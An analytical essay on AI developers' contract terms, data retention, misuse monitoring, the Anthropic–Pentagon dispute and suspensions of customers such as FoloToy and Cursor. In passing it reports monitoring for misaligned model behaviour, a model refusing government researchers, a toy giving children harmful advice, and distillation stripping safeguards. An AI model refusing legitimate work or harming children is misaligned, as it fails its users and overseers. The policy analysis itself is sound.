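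This matters because most alerts may be false. Suppose the bank's traffic forms 10,000 groups of 100 requests in a month, and one of those groups is an attack. The system in the earlier calculation would raise about 42 alarms, at most one of them real. The developer could not tell which, if any, was real from the labels alone. If the developer suspended the bank after every alarm, the assistant would rarely be online, so the developer has to rely on the bank to investigate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had explained little about how it would handle false alarms.

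CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who argued that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. Before Anthropic announced its new system, he said the companies differed over evidence, with Anthropic wanting enough text to investigate a case and OpenAI wanting to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. By November, Anthropic had adopted much the same division for customers in its beta.

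These customers also take on work that the standard terms did not give them. A customer of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has to store its conversations, pay the cloud company for the storage and find staff to answer the alerts. The monitoring that Anthropic gained the right to do in June is now partly the customer's duty.

Moving monitoring to the customer makes sense if the customer wants to catch the attacker. A bank, for example, would want to know that a thief had stolen its access key. But a company planning cyberattacks would receive the alerts about its own behaviour and could report that everything was fine. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens if a customer ignores its alerts or deletes the text early. Limiting the system to eligible customers reduces this danger only if Anthropic checks for trustworthiness when it decides who is eligible.

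### Did Anthropic drop the requirement?

The headline of Willing's early September article, which says Anthropic "drops" its retention requirement, is wrong, or at least much too simple. In November, Anthropic still listed 30-day retention as the default for every Covered Model, and it had extended the policy to two more models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9. The Stack described the September announcement more accurately, reporting that customers still had to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

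Anthropic made an exception for eligible customers, who can use the Fable models with zero data retention until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready for them. Anthropic describes this as a temporary arrangement that it can change or withdraw, including in response to misuse. Its usage policy and the checks on individual requests still apply.

The exception covers a customer's "own internal business applications". The bank could probably use it for a tool that helps its analysts read company accounts, but probably not for the assistant on its website, because anyone can use that. Companies that sell products built on Claude can pass the exception on to their own business customers, but only under terms they have agreed with Anthropic.

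The phrase "zero data retention" therefore now has two meanings. It can mean that nobody stores the conversation after processing, as under the temporary exception. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it means that the developer stores nothing but the business customer must store everything for 30 days. A bank that promised its customers it would delete their conversations immediately could keep that promise only under the first meaning.

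By late November, OpenAI's documentation also let it withdraw zero data retention from specific customers for specific models after written notice. A bank that chose OpenAI for zero data retention could therefore lose it without signing anything new. OpenAI can then move the customer to "Private Retention", under which it stores the text in encrypted form and keeps it from human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise. It can instead impose "Safety Retention" if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. Its staff may then read conversations that its systems have flagged.

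At the end of November, Anthropic offered Enterprise Frontier Safeguards through its own platform, AWS and Google Cloud, but not yet through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI had begun introducing Private Safety Processing in September and had not finished. It was also testing Private Inference with a small group of companies. As *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) explains, Private Inference uses confidential computing, which runs the model inside a protected hardware environment. The aim is to hide a customer's text from OpenAI even during processing, so any safety check would also have to run inside that environment. OpenAI had not announced a date for a wider launch.

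### The same model on different terms

A model's capability, its customers and its contract terms usually change together, but capability is nearly the same across Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Any business can use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through its trusted access programmes, with safeguards suited to work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

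The safeguards on the two versions differ according to what Anthropic knows about the customer, as with its verification programmes. Uncertainty about the model therefore can't be the only reason for strict terms, since both versions would then need the same safeguards.

Approved Mythos partners can do more with the model, but they have fewer ways to avoid data retention. Both versions are Covered Models with the same 30-day default, and Anthropic's temporary offer of zero data retention names the three Fable models but none of the Mythos ones. This is reasonable if Anthropic trusts these partners with dangerous capabilities but still wants to know if someone steals their credentials.

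The comparison has two weaknesses. Mythos customers do different work from Fable customers, so the terms may depend on the work rather than on who the customer is. Safeguards also change what a model can do in practice, so an attacker who can't get past Fable's refusals has a less capable tool than a Mythos user, even if the underlying model is identical.

OpenAI also varies its restrictions by customer. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the company said it planned to offer less restrictive cybersecurity safeguards through an access programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so Astra's answer to the same question can depend on OpenAI's assessment of the user.

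### Which explanation fits?

The tightening in June fits the uncertainty explanation fairly well. Anthropic imposed the rule on every customer by default, whatever their record, when it released models it considered a substantial step up. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic said it would not apply a similar requirement to its latest Opus model. Anthropic also expected to lose business because of the rule, so bargaining power is a poor explanation for why it wanted the rule, though its unusually capable models may have made the rule easier to impose.

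OpenAI also tightened its monitoring but kept zero data retention. Astra was its first model to reach the cybersecurity capability level it calls Critical, at which a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model works with software tools. This is stronger evidence for uncertainty than Anthropic's rule, because the monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, which could happen even when the customer is honest.

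However, a more capable model increases the possible damage as well as the uncertainty. Even if Fable 5's abilities were fully known, a developer would have more reason to watch for stolen credentials when a thief could use them to run a serious cyberattack. Much of Anthropic's argument for the 30-day rule likewise concerns who is using the model and for what, rather than what the model might be able to do.

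The relaxation in September fits the uncertainty explanation badly. If uncertainty were the reason for strict terms, they should loosen as people gain experience with a model, so Fable 5, by then 12 weeks old, should have got easier terms before its successor. Instead, Anthropic offered temporary zero data retention for Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 on the same day. Experience had not been reassuring either, as Anthropic reported in the same announcement that there was substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous few months.

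Customer pressure explains the relaxation much better. Anthropic designed the new system with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. These companies can switch to another developer, and Anthropic gave them what they asked for. The temporary exception is for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make retention difficult, so it depends on what the customer needs rather than how safe the customer is.

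The effect of OpenAI's offer is less clear. Only 13 days separated the two announcements, too short to design a system with 100 customers, so Anthropic must have started earlier. In mid-June, AWS was already telling customers they could request an exception, which AWS would consider with the developer. OpenAI's announcement may have affected when Anthropic made its own and how generous the temporary terms were. But Anthropic faced ordinary competition from the start, since OpenAI already offered zero data retention when Anthropic withdrew it.

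Anthropic's sequence resembles lending, where the lender starts with strong rights and later waives some of them. In return, Anthropic's customer pays for storage and reviews alerts. OpenAI's reserved powers work in the opposite direction and let it tighten the terms for a customer it had already approved for looser ones. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention to investigate or prevent severely risky activity, so the measure seems to be a response to what one customer might be doing rather than to doubts about the model.

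Technology is another possible explanation. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that tools such as encryption and confidential computing can improve both safety and privacy. If so, a developer can give up access to the text without giving up much monitoring, and the terms can change even if the danger, the customers and the competition stay the same. This explanation could become important for Private Inference. It is less convincing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, because cloud companies had offered private storage and customer-controlled keys for years, and Anthropic could probably have built something similar before June if it had thought it worthwhile.

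OpenAI kept zero data retention for a model that it considered critically dangerous, while Anthropic had removed it for Fable 5. OpenAI may have judged the risk differently, or its engineers may have had an alternative ready sooner. It also announced its terms ten weeks after Anthropic's rule, so it could learn from the complaints of Anthropic's customers before deciding what to offer. Two companies are too few to tell these explanations apart, especially as they faced the same kinds of attacks and competed for the same customers.

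## Contracts negotiated with Microsoft and the US military

Microsoft and the US military were large enough to negotiate their own contracts with developers, and parts of those contracts have become public through company announcements, press reports and lawsuits.

### A safety board with a veto

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. It sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and builds them into products such as the Bing search engine. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve powerful new models before either company released them. This evaluation duty was much stricter than any in the standard terms.

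In June 2024, the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed that some had. Microsoft evidently had a working copy, so the board's veto depended on Microsoft asking for permission. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money and computers, so punishing a breach would have been awkward.

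A joint review board makes sense if neither company knows what a new model will do, so it fits the uncertainty explanation fairly well. But if uncertainty were the only problem, sharing test results would have been enough. The companies needed a veto because one of them might want to release a model before the other thought it was ready, as apparently happened in India.

### Rights that depended on artificial general intelligence

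The contract also tied Microsoft's licence to capability. The licence covered only technology from before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. This arrangement resembled the contingent control in Aghion and Bolton's theory, because reaching the threshold would return control over new models from Microsoft to OpenAI.

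OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, since doing so would end its payments to Microsoft sooner, and it also knew the most about its own models. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but a company can earn $100 billion from products that are far from AGI.

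In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also made less of their agreement depend on whether AGI had been achieved, as the table shows.

| Version | Who decides whether AGI exists | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to newer technology |
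| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest |
| April 2026 | Nobody needs to, for the licence or the payments | Neither: the licence runs to 2032 and the payments to 2030 |

The October announcement did not set out a test for the panel to apply. Under the charter's definition, the panel would need a list of economically valuable work, a sample of tasks from it, and skilled people to compete with the system. If it drew n tasks at random, the standard error of a result near 50% would be

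√(0.25/n),

which is 5 percentage points for 100 tasks and 1 point for 2,500. A system that was truly better than people at 52% of tasks would fail to win a majority of 100 tasks about 38% of the time, and a majority of 2,500 about 2% of the time. If each task took a person a day, the human side of the larger test would take about ten working years.

Before sampling, which is the easiest step, the experts would have to agree on what belongs on the list, including whether physical jobs count. They would also need access to OpenAI's strongest unreleased model, with the tools and computing budget it would have in real use. OpenAI might finish a better model while they were testing that one.

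The panel would have benefited from the parties' opposing interests. OpenAI stood to gain from a finding that AGI had been reached and Microsoft from a finding that it hadn't, so each had reason to expose weaknesses in the other's evidence. A contract that tightened safety duties once a model reached a dangerous capability would lack this check, because the developer and the deployer would probably both prefer a finding that the model hadn't reached it.

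The panel arrangement lasted six months. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the AGI definition and process were unchanged (Willison, 2026). On April 27, they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and fixed OpenAI's payments until 2030, under a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the AGI clause was over. The passages Willison quotes do not mention research methods, so the smaller trigger covering those may have survived.

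The clause existed because nobody could put a date on AGI when Microsoft first invested in 2019, but conflict of interest and commercial pressure better explain how it ended. Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). The April terms let OpenAI sell through any cloud, and Microsoft stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI. Replacing the AGI trigger with fixed dates, such as 2030, also removed a likely source of litigation, because no panel has to decide whether a date has arrived.

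### What the military could do with Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using special models named Claude Gov. Two lawsuits followed, and in one of them the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued an *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that describes the terms in unusual detail.

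The Department's usage restrictions were much looser than the bank's. For example, the Department could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. But its version of the usage policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans or checking whether the Department kept its promise to follow them. It could not see the Department's prompts or the risk score Claude Gov gave each one, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. The Department did the monitoring, and it and the cloud companies tested each new model before it went into use, while Anthropic only responded to feedback and requests.

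### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" by contractors as well as the military. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for each. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to cover, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

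The argument about weapons rests mostly on uncertainty, so it should weaken as models improve and pass realistic tests. The argument about surveillance depends little on uncertainty, because a more capable model makes mass surveillance easier. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose, an objection that no test result would remove.

Later evidence gives some support to the doubts about reliability. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a November 2026 test by the evaluation firm Vals AI, in which leading models asked to find military targets also marked people and places that were not legitimate targets. The firm tested commercial models rather than Claude Gov. The result is also awkward for Anthropic because its models were among the most willing to pick targets at all.

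The Department held that the military, under elected leaders and the law, decides how to fight, not its suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. If his account is right, the objection is serious, because an officer under attack can't wait for a software company's approval. Anthropic replied that it understood the Department makes military decisions, that it had never objected to a particular operation, and that it would help the Department move to another supplier.

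In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. On February 24, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept it. He said that if the company refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are inconsistent, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

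Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations and two rulings

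Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, which different courts review. Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington.

| | District court, California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
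| Why the government acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful, permanent injunction | Exclusion from the Department's supply chain stands |

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government dropped its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was "trust", and the court found that the government's distrust came from the company's statements to the press. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech.

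The D.C. Circuit considered only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency, and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. A model that refused during combat could lead to deaths. The majority did not require hostile intent under FASCSA.

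That evidence looks weaker in the California record. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned one military operation, but Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to it. Still, the majority had a point about the future, because a clean record with one model is little evidence of how its replacement will respond to an order. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said at the hearing that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today".

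Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the same hearing. Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that disliked the model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a strong reply to the demand for a ban on all contractors, but a less complete one for a military that already depended on Claude. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues instead that a supplier able to withhold critical technology or put conditions on it creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

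Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority treated the way Anthropic trains Claude as something that could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic has no access to the model afterwards. On that view, signing the "all lawful uses" term might not have been enough. The government similarly argued in California that Anthropic could secretly build its moral judgements into a model, whatever rights the contract gave the Department. A contract term can forbid this, but the Department would have to test the model to detect it.

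On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

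The FASCSA order remains in force. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

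The agreement lets the Department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The extract also cites a 2023 Department directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons before use. For intelligence work, it lists laws and directives that the Department must follow when it handles private information.

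Critics objected that a promise to obey the law adds little to the law. The objection is strong for weapons, because the contract requires human control only where a separate rule does. The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The Department also writes its own policies, so it could relax the rule that the contract relies on.

OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether this can work. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI. It gives a date for the directive on testing, but the sentence about human control has no date and could easily mean whatever policy applies at the time.

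Within days, on March 2, OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms by adding a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with data the government has bought. Agencies can often buy such data lawfully, so the clause probably forbids something the law allows. But it begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the government could argue that the ban never covered lawful surveillance. The clause also covers only intentional use, so it does not address Amodei's worry that a model might collect more than its user intended.

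OpenAI relies less on the contract's wording than on the control it kept. It runs the models in the cloud and does not supply copies for "edge" devices, meaning computers on a drone or in the field. It controls the safeguards and can update the classifiers, the automated filters that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearance work alongside the government, and the company can end the contract if the government breaks it.

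| | Anthropic's Claude Gov terms | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Wide, with two outright bans | All lawful purposes, with limits mostly tied to existing rules |
| Where the model runs | On Department systems, out of Anthropic's reach | In the cloud only |
| Safeguards during use | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
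| Developer's staff | Respond to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and safety researchers take part |
| Stopping the model | Anthropic cannot shut it down | OpenAI controls the safeguards and can terminate for breach |

OpenAI argues that cloud-only supply rules out fully autonomous weapons, since those would need a model on the device. This seems too confident, because a model in a data centre could choose a target and send it to a drone as long as the data link held. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place. Outsiders cannot check either company's account, because OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract.

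Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* asks why the Department accepted limits from OpenAI that it had just refused from Anthropic. One answer is that OpenAI's limits leave more to the Department's own rules. But OpenAI runs the service itself, whereas Anthropic had handed over its model, so if the Department mainly feared that a supplier could disable a model mid-operation, OpenAI's design should have worried it more. The Department's choice suggests that it cared most about whether the contract acknowledged its right to decide.

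### Federal procurement clauses

Hegseth's January order made the demand on Anthropic a standard term in the Department's AI contracts. This in effect reverses the usual flow-down clause, because the largest customer wrote the rule and suppliers had to adapt their own terms to it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, moved in the same direction in March 2026, when it circulated a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause would license agencies to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and would bar suppliers from having the system refuse tasks because of the suppliers' own discretionary policies. The draft was open for comment that spring and would bind a supplier only once the GSA put it in a contract. A reseller bound by such a clause would have to let the government use the system for any lawful purpose while also complying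 with a developer's usage policy that restricts its use.

The FASCSA order also affects companies that have never negotiated with Anthropic. In March, the Department instructed officials to add the ban to current and future contracts with defence suppliers. According to Mondaq's article, however, a contractor has no duty to remove Anthropic's products or certify that it doesn't use them until a contracting officer directs it to in writing.

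Some of those contractors may have a separate complaint about Anthropic's rules. In November, Michael told CNBC that the company's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those terms forbid far more than the two bans in the negotiated version. Michael may have been describing the standard usage policy, which applies to weapons manufacturers that buy Claude as ordinary customers. NDTV reports that the rules Anthropic announced in October bar these manufacturers from building targeting or fire control software.

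### Who decides on use

Uncertainty about capability played a part in the military dispute, and both sides cited it. Amodei doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Department doubted that Claude would obey. But the government conceded that other companies' models were equally opaque and kept buying them, so uncertainty can't be the main reason it treated Claude differently.

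The parties' interests clearly conflicted, though not in quite the same way as Anthropic's and the bank's. The military would gain from unrestricted use, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on bystanders or on Americans under surveillance. Anthropic would lose little money from that harm and could have kept a profitable customer by agreeing. It acted more like a guardian for people outside the contract. The Department's best reply is that protecting those people is already the job of elected officials, and nobody elected Anthropic. Anthropic's best reply is that officials can choose another supplier but cannot make a company sell something it considers unsafe (at least without the Defense Production Act).

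Bargaining power shaped the result even more visibly. The Department had persuaded Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions before the dispute became public, and Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers raised no such concerns. The Department could also threaten losses on a scale that an ordinary deployer cannot. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the value of its agreement with the Department, which was worth up to $200 million over two years.

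Anthropic had bargaining power too, because its models were unusually good. The Department kept negotiating after declaring the company a threat. By April, the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had begun using it, according to press reports.

These contracts are a poor guide to what most large customers negotiate. Outsiders know about Anthropic's because the talks failed and ended in court, and about OpenAI's because the company wanted to defend it in public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. A company that quietly agreed with its developer on sensible testing duties would not appear in these sources, so they probably overrepresent disputes over control and customers powerful enough to pursue them.

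Share offerings may reveal a few more contracts. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The disclosure rules for public companies now apply to it, but they generally require a company to file a contract made in the ordinary course of business only if it depends substantially on that contract. The company may also redact confidential terms that investors don't need. A developer might have to file its agreement with a cloud company that carries much of its business, but it would rarely have to file one with a single bank.

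## How suspension and termination rights have been used

A right to suspend a customer protects people only if somebody notices the problem and the developer acts. Only a few cases in which a developer cut off a business customer are public, and they differ a lot in who first identified the problem and what concerned the developer.

### A talking teddy bear

FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sold a $99 plush bear called Kumma that talked to children through a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma and three other AI toys. The group found that the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations of more than ten minutes (The National, 2025).

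PIRG published its results on November 13, 2025, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. By November 14, the date CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) gives for PIRG's statement, OpenAI had told the group that it had suspended FoloToy for violating OpenAI's policies. Futurism reported that FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its toys and began a safety audit.

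OpenAI intervened about a day after PIRG's report on the AI teddy bear came out. That was fast, but it is little evidence of how well OpenAI monitors its developers, because children could have been having such conversations with the bear for months. In Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that its rules apply to every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them". The statement doesn't say that OpenAI's systems flagged the bear before PIRG did, which the company would have had good reason to mention.

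The suspension may also have stopped only some of the harmful conversations, because Kumma's owners could choose which company's model powered the bear. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore writes that the sexual conversations came from GPT-4o, while the bear gave its tips on finding knives, pills and matches when it ran on a model from Mistral. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) attributes the advice about matches to GPT-4o instead. If Landymore is right, OpenAI could not have stopped the tips by suspending FoloToy, and only FoloToy could remove the bear from sale regardless of which model it ran on.

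### A week of testing

FoloToy put its toys back on sale about ten days after the suspension, following what it called "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules". Landymore then looked at the web page where owners pick a model for Kumma and found two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. Neither company answered when Futurism asked whether OpenAI had officially restored access.

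MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice*, however, reports that FoloToy's website now said the toy used Coze, a ByteDance chatbot service. Both reports could be accurate, because the bear had previously offered a choice of models. Nobody outside the two companies knows what conditions, if any, OpenAI set for FoloToy's return.

R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Futurism that a week seemed "on the short side". Whether it was too short depends on how rare a failure FoloToy was trying to rule out. If a fraction p of conversations goes badly wrong, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent test conversations is

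(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If a failure occurs in one conversation in 1,000, the chance that testing misses it falls to 5% after about 3,000 conversations. At ten minutes each, those would take 500 hours, or about a week of full-time work for a dozen people. For a failure in one conversation in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 conversations and 5,000 hours. If 5,000 bears each had one conversation a day, a failure that rare would still reach a child about every two days. Software that simulates the child can speed up testing, but someone has to check that it behaves like a child.

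Landymore suspects that FoloToy fixed the bear mostly by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. If so, the bear improved because of the developer's work on the model rather than the deployer's testing of the toy. The replacement would also count against the idea that uncertainty makes developers strict. OpenAI had just suspended FoloToy over a children's product, yet the product apparently came back with a model that had been on the market for a few weeks at most.

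On paper, the deployer was supposed to test the toy before selling it, and the developer was supposed to watch for misuse. In practice, a consumer group did the testing that led to the suspension, and FoloToy did its audit after children already had the bear. The case shows that OpenAI will use its suspension right against a small customer that has publicly embarrassed it, but leaves open what OpenAI does about a toy that nobody has tested.

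### How easy it is to sign up

Later, in 2026, PIRG went through the sign-up process at five developers to check what they ask new customers before letting them build something. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", according to PIRG as quoted by Futurism, and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

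This evidence is useful because PIRG could gather it without waiting for a scandal, but it covers only the start of the developer's relationship with a customer. A developer could let anyone build a prototype and look more closely when traffic grows, and PIRG's simulated bear never had thousands of users. A question on a form works only if the customer answers honestly, but it takes almost no effort to ask, and a false answer would give the developer a clear breach to act on later.

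### Cursor and its new owner

OpenAI's dispute over Cursor, a code editor in which programmers can use models from several developers, did not concern a dangerous product. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX then owned both Cursor and xAI's Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's.

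On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX it would end its custom agreement with Cursor, which SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the agreement gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken them before. Twitter had breached its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule.

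OpenAI proposed to shut off Cursor's access to its models on November 12, 76 days after the announcement and 90 days after the purchase closed. OpenAI described this as the maximum notice the contract provided. Until then, Cursor could keep the models it already had but would get no new ones, including Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that Cursor could choose an earlier date.

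OpenAI did not cut off access on November 12. It extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2, the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's best model. Three months earlier, OpenAI had refused to supply this customer with any future model.

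OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs, and that it has also improved its own safeguards. The companies have not published the protections. They also did not disclose the financial terms, as The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* notes, so outsiders can't tell how much payment from SpaceX influenced OpenAI's reversal.

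### Was it about safety?

OpenAI mentions safety in its announcement, but the breaches it describes mostly concern other issues. Musk's admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. A developer loses business if a rival copies its model this way. Distillation can also be a safety problem, since the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't make that argument in the announcement.

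OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for withdrawing its models from Cursor, since it sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". Before the cutoff, OpenAI also recommended Codex to the affected programmers, who could install it as an extension inside Cursor.

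Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access key. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that this would work for chat and some agent tasks but not for features such as autocomplete and background agents. The arrangement has some safety value because OpenAI would know each customer and could suspend one without suspending the rest. It does less to prevent distillation, because the editor still has to display the answers and its owner might be able to collect them unless something else stops it.

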